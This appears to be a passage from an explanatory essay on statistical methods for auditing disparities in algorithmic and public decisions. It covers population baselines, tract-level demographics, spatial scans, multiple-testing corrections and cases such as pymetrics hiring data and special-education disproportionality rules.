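Resident population is a more disputed benchmark for police stops, because the people on a street at a given hour may not resemble those who live there. Commuters, shoppers and young people may be out more than you would expect from the census. Police also patrol some areas far more than others.

New York's police recorded about half a million pedestrian stops in 2006. Roughly half the people they stopped were Black, about twice the Black share of the city's residents. Greg Ridgeway of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared the stops with descriptions of crime suspects instead. On that benchmark, police had stopped Black pedestrians 20 to 30 percent less often than expected, so the same stops showed either a large excess or a shortfall, depending on the benchmark used.

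In *Floyd v. City of New York* in 2013, a federal judge pointed out a serious flaw in the suspect benchmark. Nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons, and there is no reason to assume that innocent pedestrians resemble crime suspects. Benchmarks from police records can also reflect police bias. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will make more arrests there, and a comparison with arrests will make the extra stops look proportionate. Housing inspectors have a similar problem if they use past violations to measure need.

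In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Ridgeway avoided some of this argument by comparing traffic stops made at the same time of evening in different seasons, when it was sometimes light and sometimes dark. If officers use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight, when officers can see them better. The test works without an estimate of who is on the road, as long as the mix of drivers at a given hour does not change with the light. An auditor with access to a site selector could try something similar by hiding neighbourhood demographics from the software and checking whether its list of sites changes. Other data, such as land prices, could still reveal much of the same information, so an unchanged list would not rule out bias.

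### Two baselines in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using both an outside population and an internal pool as baselines. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns and send shortlists to employers. The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings.

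Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. Women were overrepresented, at 51.5 percent of candidates and 47.6 percent of the labour force. People aged 55 and over were 15.6 percent of the labour force but absent from the agency's data. The agency may have failed to register them, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. The last explanation seems quite likely, because discrimination rarely excludes every member of such a large group.

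The agency's own pool could not have revealed this gap, since a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

The internal comparisons revealed different problems. Shortlisting was less even than hiring. Women were 49.8 percent of the people hired, not significantly below their share of candidates. The formula for converting shares gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

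| Shortlisting rates compared | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Women to men, jobs paying under €15,000 | 1.010 |
| Women to men, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 0.786 |
| Women to men, jobs paying over €24,000 | 0.829 |
| Women to men, part-time jobs | 1.032 |
| Women to men, full-time jobs | 0.758 |
| Women to men, ages 46–55 | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates to men | 0.295 |

Women's disadvantage in full-time and better-paid work did not show in the overall hiring figures. In real estate and architecture, women's share of the agency's candidates was 26 percentage points below their share of the labour market, though the match between sectors is approximate. Women then made up 27.0 percent of matched candidates but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. An audit of shortlisting alone would have missed the earlier, larger gap.

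The ratios are less certain than they look. The audit appears to count pairings rather than people, so one candidate can appear many times and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The 285 entries for non-binary candidates could represent far fewer individuals. Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded none of them to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5 percent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate zero out of 285 would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The figures for missing data are inconsistent. The paper reports that 24 percent of records lack gender information, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly the whole dataset.

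Neither baseline was ideal. The labour force includes people with secure jobs who don't need an employment agency, so unemployed residents would have been a better measure of need. The data on the agency's candidates didn't include skills or experience, so the audit can't separate unequal treatment of similar candidates from differences between candidates. It also does not identify whether the platform, the staff or the employers caused the gaps.

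### Residents or the eligible pool?

The case for comparing with residents is that they include people shut out by past decisions. If a suburb vetoes housing or a school district avoids recruiting at Black colleges, the census still counts the people they exclude. An agency also can't change the resident population to improve its result as easily as it can change a waiting list or an eligibility rule. In *Hazelwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier view that fair hiring should in time produce a workforce roughly representative of the community, but noted that the law does not require a match.

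The eligible pool is a useful baseline because it isolates the decision under audit. If zoning has removed every lot in the suburbs, a city that blames its software could replace the vendor and get much the same list. A need baseline also accounts for differences in need that a baseline of all residents ignores. A programme for poor renters, for example, should not spread its homes evenly between rich and poor households. A need baseline works best when it uses an independent survey, because the agency's own records leave out people who never asked for help.

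For a public housing programme, the comparison with residents should carry more weight, preferably limited to residents in need. Families who can't find a home are just as badly off whether the exclusion happened in the zoning code or in the software. For a dispute with a software vendor, comparing the chosen sites with the eligible pool is fairer. An auditor with a list of eligible lots can report both *s*/*e* and *e*/*b*, so the city can see whether to change the algorithm or the rules.

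## How well does a neighbourhood's profile describe the people affected?

Whichever baseline auditors pick, they also need demographic figures for the chosen sites. A building lot has no demographics of its own, so they use the racial makeup and income of the surrounding area, usually the census tract. This substitution can introduce errors larger than the disparity under study.

### Labels and averages

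The label "majority-minority" treats a tract that is 51 percent minority the same as one that is 95 percent. In the invented city of 100 equally populous tracts, 40 are majority-minority and minorities make up 46 percent of residents. Suppose an algorithm could pick either of these lists of ten tracts:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share in the majority-minority tracts chosen | 51, 52, 52, 54 and 56% | 95% in each of three |
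| Minority share in the other tracts chosen | 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14% | 45% in each of seven |
| Sites in majority-minority tracts (city: 40%) | 50% | 30% |
| Representation ratio by label | 1.25 (too many) | 0.75 (too few) |
| Average minority share (city: 46%) | 31% | 60% |
| Representation ratio by average | 0.67 (too few) | 1.30 (too many) |

Under a 20 percent relative band, the label and the average produce opposite flags on both lists. If the city moved sites out of majority-minority tracts in response to the label on list A, it would probably worsen the shortfall in the average.

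Averaging the tracts' shares is usually better than labelling each tract by a cutoff, because the average uses the exact shares. The Urban Institute's tool uses averages, while AURA's developers used labels. But an average can hide segregation. Ten tracts at 46 percent have the same average as five at 92 percent and five at zero, so an auditor should also publish the individual shares.

The choice could change the verdict on AURA. Counting labels gave AURA's list a representation ratio of 0.65, which is clearly low enough to flag. Ten of the 24 sites are in majority-minority tracts. If we again assume that minorities average 91 percent of residents in New York's majority-minority tracts and 30 percent elsewhere, the average minority share across the sites would be about 55 percent. Dividing that by the city's 69 percent gives a ratio of 0.80, which just passes.

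### Survey error

Labels also magnify the sampling error in the American Community Survey's tract estimates. Joyce and Malec (2009) studied whether data from nearby tracts could make these estimates more precise, using tracts on the Delmarva Peninsula on the US east coast. Using nearby data in this way can make neighbouring tracts look more alike, which makes it harder for an auditor to find differences between them.

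Suppose every estimate in list A has a margin of error of 8 percentage points at the 90 percent confidence level the Census Bureau uses for its published margins. The standard error is then 8/1.645, or 4.9 points. A tract with an estimate of 52 percent has about a one in three chance of actually being below 50. The chance that all five majority-minority labels are correct is about 18 percent. If just one is wrong, four of the ten sites are in majority-minority tracts, which matches the city's 40 percent and eliminates the apparent surplus.

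The average is much more stable. If the errors are independent, its standard error is 4.9/√10, or about 1.5 points, so survey error could not plausibly explain the 15-point shortfall. An auditor can avoid sampling error in the race figures by using the census held every ten years, but those figures go out of date, and that census does not cover income.

### Residents and beneficiaries

Even a perfect tract average does not reveal who uses a service. Suppose a service reaches a fraction *f* of a tract's residents, and minorities are a fraction *m* of the tract. The minority share of users is lowest when other residents take as many places as they can, and highest when minority residents do. It must therefore lie between

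(*m* + *f* − 1)/*f* and *m*/*f*

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In a tract that is 38 percent minority, a library that serves 80 percent of residents must have between 22.5 and 47.5 percent minority users. A job-training centre that serves 5 percent of residents could have no minority users or nothing else. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that the people in question resemble the average of their area.

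Housing is harder still, because the tenants usually come from outside the tract. If a city built 60 flats in a tract that is 10 percent minority and let most of them to minority families, an audit based on tracts would count the site towards a shortfall for minorities. The opposite error is possible too. The tract's profile is more useful for studying who lives near a new building and is affected by its construction noise, the extra customers it brings to local shops and its possible effect on rents.

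### Redrawn boundaries

Four blocks of 1,000 residents each form a square. The two western blocks are 80 percent minority and the two eastern blocks are 10 percent. If a tract boundary runs north to south between them, the western tract is 80 percent minority and the eastern tract is 10 percent, so a site in the north-west block is in a majority-minority tract. If the boundary runs east to west instead, both tracts are 45 percent minority and the same site is no longer in a majority-minority tract.

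Results can change with the size of the areas or the position of their boundaries, even if nobody moves. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. A housing agency can't redraw census tracts, but it may be able to choose between tracts, ZIP codes and community districts after seeing the results for each. One precaution is to report results for several types of area. *The Role of Geographic Scale in Monitoring Environmental Justice* (Cutter, Holm and Clark, 1996) examined the same toxic and hazardous waste facilities in South Carolina by county, tract and block group, a subdivision of a tract.

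### Who lives near hazardous waste?

Research on hazardous-waste facilities shows how much the choice of area can matter. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), by the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice, compared ZIP code areas across the country. Minorities averaged 24 percent of the population in areas with one commercial facility and 12 percent in areas with none. In areas with two or more facilities, or one of the country's five largest landfills, the average was 38 percent. The commission concluded that race had been a factor in where the facilities went.

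Anderton, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Hazardous Waste Facilities*, used census tracts to repeat an earlier comparison of ZIP code areas. They found no consistent, statistically significant difference in racial makeup between tracts with and without a facility. After adding the surrounding tracts, they concluded that the earlier result depended on using the larger ZIP code areas, which had more minority residents around their edges.

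Other researchers disagreed as well. *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed ten studies, mainly of hazardous-waste sites. Three found that minorities were more likely to live nearby, four found that they were less likely to or that there was no significant association, and three had results that depended on the method. The studies also differed in which facilities they covered and how they defined a minority.

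Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, held the facilities and the census year constant and changed only the method. They mapped 608 facilities, checking most locations with the companies themselves, and used 1990 census figures. They first compared tracts that contained a facility with all others. Then they drew a one-mile circle around each facility and estimated who lived inside it in two ways. One counted a whole tract if at least half of its area was inside the circle. The other, areal apportionment, counted the same fraction of a tract's population as of its area. For tracts with population *Pᵢ*, minority share *mᵢ* and a fraction *wᵢ* of their area inside, the minority share is

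Σ *wᵢPᵢmᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢPᵢ*

| Method | Minority share near facilities | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts containing a facility | 25.4% | 24.2% | +1.2 points |
| Within one mile, counting whole tracts | 46.2% | 24.0% | +22.2 points |
| Within one mile, areal apportionment | 43.2% | 24% | +19 points |

The gap grew because the population of many host tracts did not closely match the population living near the facility. Mohai and Saha found in *Reassessing racial and socioeconomic disparities in environmental justice research* (2006) that 49 percent of facilities were within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary, and 71 percent were within half a mile. People just across the boundary counted as living elsewhere. Some host tracts were also so large that people who lived far from a facility counted as its neighbours. The largest covered more than 7,500 square miles.

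The two teams reached different conclusions, but both found larger minority populations in the areas around the host tracts. Anderton and colleagues said that whether these populations faced greater risk depended on how quickly danger falls with distance, which researchers knew little about. Mohai and Saha's maps made it much harder to dismiss the surrounding tracts as too far away, although the two researchers measured distance rather than exposure to pollution.

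The choice of method also changed the apparent explanation for where facilities were. After controlling for income, jobs and education, Mohai and Saha found that the Black and Hispanic shares of the population helped to predict facility locations when they used the one-mile circle, but not when they used host tracts. An auditor who looked only at host tracts might have concluded that class mattered and race did not.

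Some of the 20-point gap is probably a difference between city and countryside. Of the 608 facilities, 519 were in metropolitan areas, while "elsewhere" included the rest of the country. Mohai and Saha partly controlled for this by comparing the facilities with 608 random points, 519 of them also in metropolitan areas, and race still mattered. But random points in a metropolitan area can easily fall in its thinly populated outskirts, so I would not treat the whole gap as evidence about siting decisions.

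No single distance suits every audit. The 2024 edition of the EPA's *Technical Guidance for Assessing Environmental Justice in Regulatory Analysis* acknowledged this and advised analysts to try several. At New York City's average density, a one-mile circle would hold about 90,000 people, far too many to describe the neighbours of one block of flats, while a quarter-mile circle would hold about 5,700. Circles also rely on area averages, and areal apportionment assumes people are spread evenly within each tract. *Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Residential Proximity to Polluting Industrial Facilities* avoids both problems by measuring distances from the homes of individual survey respondents.

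### Scanning many regions

An auditor can also search the data for areas where outcomes differ, instead of choosing one set of areas in advance. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. The method scans many overlapping regions and tests whether people inside each one receive favourable decisions at a different rate from people outside it.

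Suppose *P* of *N* people receive a favourable decision, including *p* of the *n* people inside a region. If location makes no difference, everyone has the same chance, *r* = *P*/*N*, and the likelihood of the observed outcomes is

L₀ = *r*ᴾ(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ᴾ

Under the alternative, the rate inside the region, *a* = *p*/*n*, can differ from the rate outside, *b* = (*P* − *p*)/(*N* − *n*). Its likelihood, L₁, is the same expression calculated separately for the people inside and the people outside, with the two results multiplied. The region's score is ln(L₁/L₀), and the test statistic is the highest score of any region.

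Searching thousands of regions will always turn up some that look unusual. To allow for this, Sacharidis and colleagues simulate many worlds in which everyone stays in the same place but receives a favourable decision at random with probability *r*. They repeat the search in each world and record the highest score. If the highest score from the real data ranks *k*th among all *w* scores, including itself, the p-value is *k*/*w*. A result at their 0.005 level therefore needs at least 199 simulated worlds.

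The researchers tried this on 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America in 2021, 62 percent of them approvals. When they divided the country into a fine grid, scores above 9.6 were significant. One cell in northern California, with almost 8,000 decisions and an approval rate of 84 percent, scored about 1,000. A cell in Iowa with five refusals and no approvals looked more extreme, but the formula gives it a score of only 4.8. The paper reports 0.96, which would fit a single refusal, but both scores are below the threshold. In a separate search of 2,000 squares of different sizes, the researchers found 700 that were significant and reduced these to 28 that did not overlap.

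A significant region is a place to investigate. The test does not consider income or race, and applicants in northern California, for example, may have had higher incomes. The test also treats each decision as independent. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* compares the classical scan with versions that allow for correlation between neighbouring places. If neighbours have similar finances, simulated data that ignore this will contain too few natural clusters, and the scan will flag too many clusters in the real data.

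For AURA, the scan would have the opposite problem. A region with none of the 24 chosen sites would score about 24 × ln(*N*/(*N* − *n*)), where *N* is the total number of parcels and *n* is the number in the region. The region would need to contain about a third of the 12,847 parcels to score above 9.6. The right cutoff for AURA would differ, but a scan of so few sites could clearly miss the exclusion of a large district.

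Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, review later work on these scans. One newer method compares pairs of areas that are similar in legitimate respects but differ in a protected characteristic such as race, which is closer to what most auditors want to know. Lettich and colleagues warn that someone could still hide a disparity by merging an affected area with neighbouring areas that were treated fairly, and that there is no principled rule for choosing the size of the areas.

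Their own method assigns each person to all the areas where they regularly spend time, instead of assuming they belong to only one. It then looks for combinations of areas whose visitors get different outcomes. For example, a lender might approve 40 percent of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, but 60 percent of everyone else. The method detected such patterns in thousands of artificial datasets. For a clinic or bus stop, it would work better than a tract average, but it requires records of people's movements, which a city may have good reason not to collect.

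### Phone data that matched the census

A sample can match census totals and still miss people, as an audit of phone-location data from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic shows. SafeGraph, a data company, had location data from about 47 million devices in the United States, which public agencies used to plan their response. To check whether its sample was representative, the company estimated each device's home neighbourhood, assigned the device that neighbourhood's demographic mix, and compared the national totals with the census. It concluded that its data were well sampled across demographic groups.

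This check could not detect whether a group was underrepresented in the phone data within a neighbourhood. Suppose every neighbourhood is 20 percent elderly, but elderly people own only 5 percent of the tracked phones. The method assigns each phone the makeup of its neighbourhood, so it would still report that 20 percent of the owners are elderly.

In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) found a better source in the records of North Carolina's 2018 general election, which list the age and race of each person who voted in person. They linked 539,607 voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data. They calculated each place's coverage by taking the number of devices on election day, subtracting the average for the days before and after to remove ordinary visitors, and dividing by the number of voters.

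Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). A rank correlation of 0 means no association, and −1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. To check whether the polling places themselves were responsible, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. Both correlations were more negative on election day than on any of those weekdays, which gives a p-value of 1/41, or 0.024.

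These correlations are weak, but they could have had a large effect on policy. Coston and colleagues calculated what would happen if officials distributed supplies such as masks in proportion to SafeGraph's traffic instead of the number of voters. Places with older and more non-white voters would get 37 percent less, while places with younger and whiter voters would get 33 percent more. The figures come from one state in 2018, and phone ownership and SafeGraph's data may have changed since.

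Coston and colleagues also warn against the ecological fallacy in their own results. They had the race and age of individual voters but only total device counts for each polling place, so they could show that SafeGraph covered some places less well but could not show that it missed particular people. A housing auditor who wants to know who benefited would need a list of tenants equivalent to the voter file, and that list does not exist until people move in.

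## What goes wrong when many groups, places and periods are tested?

An auditor with a list of tenants can compare it with the population baseline by race, sex, age and disability, for every district and every year. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

If *m* tests are independent and each has an error rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For 14 tests at the usual 5 percent, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. For 98 tests it is over 99 percent. Tolerance bands raise false alarms more often. When the baseline is 41 percent, the relative 20 percent band flags a fair lottery for 24 sites 41 percent of the time. If eight cities each held such a lottery, the band would flag at least one of them 98.5 percent of the time.

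Real tests are rarely independent, since a surplus for one group means a shortfall for another. If all 14 tests were copies of the same test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be only 5 percent. However the tests overlap, that chance can't exceed 14 × 5 percent, or 70 percent.

### Two error rates and two corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests the auditor considers together. The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are false alarms, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Suppose an auditor tests 100 districts, of which ten are biased, and each test detects a real bias 80 percent of the time and flags an unbiased district 5 percent of the time. On average, the auditor gets eight correct flags and 4.5 false flags, so about 36 percent of the flags are false.

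Each rate has a standard correction. Suppose a city runs a separate test in each of ten districts to check whether its inspection software neglects majority-minority tracts. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that chance alone would create a disparity at least as large as the one observed.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
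| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, the city would flag six districts. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.005 and leaves one district flagged. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent even if the tests overlap.

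The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The p-value at rank *k* has a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and the city flags the district at the highest-numbered rank that meets its limit, along with every district ranked before it. Here that is rank 4, so the city flags four districts, including the one at rank 2, even though its p-value of 0.012 is above its own limit.

Only the final cutoff matters. If the city flags every p-value up to 0.019, ten fair districts would produce at most 0.19 false alarms on average, just under 5 percent of four flags. A cutoff of 0.041 would allow 0.41 false alarms among six flags, or about 7 percent, which is too many. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

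### What a correction costs

Both corrections protect the audited party from false alarms but also make real disparities easier to miss. If a single test at the 5 percent level would detect a given disparity 80 percent of the time, a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests lowers that chance to 46 percent, and a correction for 98 tests lowers it to 25 percent.

An agency can reduce the number of districts flagged by adding tests. If the city in the example added ten districts where nothing was wrong, every Benjamini–Hochberg limit would halve. Only the district with a p-value of 0.001 would still be flagged, even though the city's treatment of the other three had not changed. An auditor should therefore choose the family of tests before seeing the data, and should not let the agency fill it with comparisons nobody was worried about.

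### Comparing with the highest group

Having many groups also distorts the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest observed rate. That rate is usually high partly by chance. Suppose ten groups of 30 people all have a true selection rate of 50 percent. The highest observed rate will average about 64 percent. A group with an observed rate of 50 percent then has an impact ratio of about 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule, even though the process treats everyone alike.

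If the true selection rate is 50 percent in each of two groups of 30, the highest observed rate averages about 55 percent, and a group at exactly 50 percent has a ratio of 0.91 to that rate. With ten groups of 3,000, the ratio is 0.97. Low selection rates make the exaggeration worse. If the true rate is 10 percent and there are ten groups of 30, a group at exactly 10 percent has a ratio of about 0.53.

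An ordinary significance test doesn't fix this, because it assumes the auditor chose the two groups before looking at their results. If four equally large groups share the same true rate, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will still be significant at the 5 percent level about 20 percent of the time.

The auditor could instead compare each group with everyone else combined. This avoids using a reference group whose rate is highest partly by luck, but it understates the gaps when several groups are disadvantaged, because each lowers the rate the others are compared with. If three equal groups have rates of 60, 40 and 40 percent, each of the lower two has a ratio of 0.67 to the highest group but 0.80 to the other two combined. The auditor can avoid both problems by simulating the whole process with every group given the same chance, then checking how often a gap as large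 as the real one appears between any two groups.

### Pymetrics: 1,746 positions

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) faced these questions on a large scale in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's own database. The model then decided whether to recommend each applicant, and employers usually reject those it does not recommend.

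The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had already published an analysis that pooled all applications and found no racial group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result, then tested each position separately because the federal hiring guidelines apply job by job. A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the group with the highest selection rate was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

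| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | After Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction changed the Hispanic result most. Testing 748 positions at a 5 percent error rate would produce about 37 flags by chance, not many fewer than the 46 in the data. For Black applicants, chance would produce about 39 flags, so it cannot plausibly explain the 136 in the data. These estimates are rough because requiring a ratio below 0.8 reduces false alarms, while comparing with the highest group increases them. If the p-values are accurate, about four of the 82 flags that remain after the correction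 should be false alarms on average.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, or 26 percent of all their applications. If the models had recommended them for these positions at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 applications would have passed, which implies an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations. Both shortfalls are probably a little high because the positions were selected for their large gaps. Pymetrics said it tried to remove such disparities from every model before using it.

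Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on who is using the results. A regulator scanning every position needs to know how many of its flags will be mistakes. But the strength of a rejected applicant's claim about one job doesn't depend on what happened to applicants at 155 other employers. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main results but say that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

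### Pooling and splitting

Pooling the pymetrics data hid the disparities in some positions because positions with little or no disparity diluted them. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the disparities. Only architecture and engineering, which had no more than a dozen positions, had a combined ratio below 0.8 for any group (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants).

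Pooling positions can also create a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose an algorithm recommends 80 percent of applicants for one job and 20 percent for another, regardless of race. If 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled recommendation rates are 68 and 32 percent. The impact ratio is 0.47, even though both groups have the same recommendation rate within each job.

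Splitting avoids both errors but leaves each test with less data. If a position has 30 Black and 30 white applicants, with true recommendation rates of 44 and 58 percent, the true impact ratio is 0.76, but a significance test would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. More than half of the 1,746 positions had no usable test for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, partly because they excluded those positions and about 60 percent of applicants had not reported their race.

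An auditor can recover some of the lost information by calculating the shortfall within each position and then adding the shortfalls. Suppose 50 positions each have 20 Black and 20 white applicants, and an algorithm recommends 20 people for each position. An even-handed process would recommend ten Black applicants per position on average, but the algorithm recommends eight. In a single position, the shortfall is 1.25 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Across all 50, it is 100 people, or almost nine standard deviations. Because the auditor compares applicants only within each position, differences in where people apply do not create a false disparity. Disparities in opposite directions can still cancel out, as when a firm recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

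Testing each position separately also doesn't show what happens to one person across several applications. Four percent of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation from pymetrics, more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same check on an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. They also simulated pymetrics applicants applying more widely. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

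### Subgroups

Auditors can also split people into groups in different ways. Suppose a rent-relief programme approves 80 percent of Black men and of white women, but 20 percent of Black women and of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50 percent for each race and each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would find no disparity.

Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits give 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, subgroups, because a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each trait. Most will contain few people or none. Kearns and colleagues proposed using a learning algorithm to search for the worst violation instead of checking every subgroup, and showed that this search can be computationally hard. They also weighted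 each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, which limits the influence of tiny groups. The drawback is that a 50-point gap for 1 percent of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for half of them.

An audit that applied a Bonferroni correction for 59,048 tests would detect almost nothing. The correction is also stricter than necessary because subgroups overlap, as Black women and Black women over 40 do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), by John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, accounts for this overlap with the bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the audit by drawing a new sample from the existing data, with replacement. In a simple version, the auditor does this thousands of times, calculates every subgroup's error in each new sample and records the largest, measured in standard errors. The auditor then finds the value that 95 percent of these maximums fall below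 and uses it to set the width of every subgroup's interval. About 95 percent of the time, all the intervals should contain their true values simultaneously, so the auditor can look for the worst group after seeing the data without invalidating the result.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that bounds that hold for all groups at once let auditors both flag groups for which a model performs badly and certify acceptable performance. These bounds require wider intervals. A 95 percent interval for a single group extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With 98 independent groups, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard errors to keep 95 percent confidence across all of them, so the audit would need roughly three times as much data to be as precise.

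### Ninety-eight ratios for each school district

American law already requires an audit of this kind in special education. A district that identifies too many children from one group as disabled may be putting them in separate classes they don't need. The federal rule, eCFR's *Determining significant disproportionality*, requires each state to compare seven racial and ethnic groups in every school district across 14 categories: identification with any disability, identification with each of six specific conditions such as autism, and seven kinds of placement or discipline. With one ratio for each group in each category, a district can have up to 98 ratios a year.

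The risk ratio is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate among all other children in the district. If a district identifies 32 of its 200 Black children as having a learning disability (16 percent) and 100 of its 2,000 other children (5 percent), the ratio is 3.2. When the district has too few other children for a comparison, the state compares the group with children from other groups across the state.

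The rule does not require a significance test. States limit false alarms in three other ways:

- They choose a threshold that the ratio must exceed. Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education and South Dakota Department of Education's *How to Review Significant Disproportionality Reports* (2026) both give 3.0.
- They set a minimum number of children with the outcome and a minimum number in the group. The federal government presumes that minimums of up to 10 and 30 are reasonable. South Dakota uses exactly those, while Massachusetts uses 10 and 20.
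- They may wait until a district has exceeded the threshold for up to three consecutive years, and may exempt districts that are making reasonable progress.

Massachusetts recently raised its minimum number of children with the outcome from six to ten, to avoid flagging districts because of very small groups. A rough calculation suggests that this matters when 98 ratios are tested. If a group's true risk equals that of its classmates, a false alarm is most likely when the minimum is just over three times the expected number of cases. When two cases are expected, chance produces six or more about 1.7 percent of the time, but when 3.3 are expected, it produces ten or more about 0.2 percent of the time.

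The three-year wait is stronger still. Even if every ratio had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, and the years were independent, a district with 98 ratios would face a chance of only about 1.2 percent that any one of them would exceed the threshold three years in a row. (In practice a child identified in one year often stays identified in the next, so a run of bad luck can last.)

These safeguards also miss real disparities. If a district suspends 9 of 40 disabled Black pupils and 5 percent of the others, the risk ratio is 4.5, but a state that sets a minimum of ten suspended pupils need not calculate it. A disparity large enough to exceed the threshold in 80 percent of years has only a 51 percent chance of doing so three years in a row, and children could spend those three years in the wrong classroom.

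A flagged district must spend 15 percent of its main federal special-education grant on addressing the disparity. In Kansas, officials decide whether to flag a district from the numbers alone, without considering its policies, according to the Kansas State Department of Education's *Significant Disproportionality Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that about 5 percent of districts were flagged in 2020–21, after the number doubled in two years.

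Researchers disagree about whether risk ratios measure the right thing, and correcting for multiple tests would not resolve that. Daniel Losen of the National Center for Youth Law told K-12 Dive that racial disparities in special education are large and persistent, especially in discipline. Paul Morgan of the University at Albany finds that pupils of colour are less likely to be identified as disabled than otherwise similar white pupils from English-speaking families. They could both be right, because Losen's point about discipline concerns children already identified, while Morgan compares children with similar needs, and the risk ratio does not adjust for need.

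The rule was still in force in June 2026, and its text had not changed since 2016. K-12 Dive reported in July that the Education Department planned to propose amendments in August, but did not say what they would be. There were no reports of a published proposal by early December.

### Choosing what to publish

A separate change could make it harder to see how states run these tests. In August 2025 the Education Department proposed in the Federal Register to drop significant disproportionality from the forms that states submit each year. According to the Council for Exceptional Children, an association of special educators, the department said it wanted to reduce paperwork, not rescind the rule. But states use those forms to report changes to their methods, and Education Week's *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (2025) explains that the department used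 them to check whether the changes were reasonable. A state that raised its threshold from 3 to 4 could report fewer unequal districts even if no district had improved.

Developers have more freedom than states, since they can usually choose which groups, cities or dates to report. If the baseline is 41 percent, a selector that gives each of 24 sites a 30 percent chance of being in a majority-minority tract passes the relative band 40 percent of the time. Across eight cities, it will pass in at least one 98 percent of the time, and the developer can publish that city as a case study. An opponent of a perfectly fair selector would have about the same chance of finding a city among the eight where it failed.

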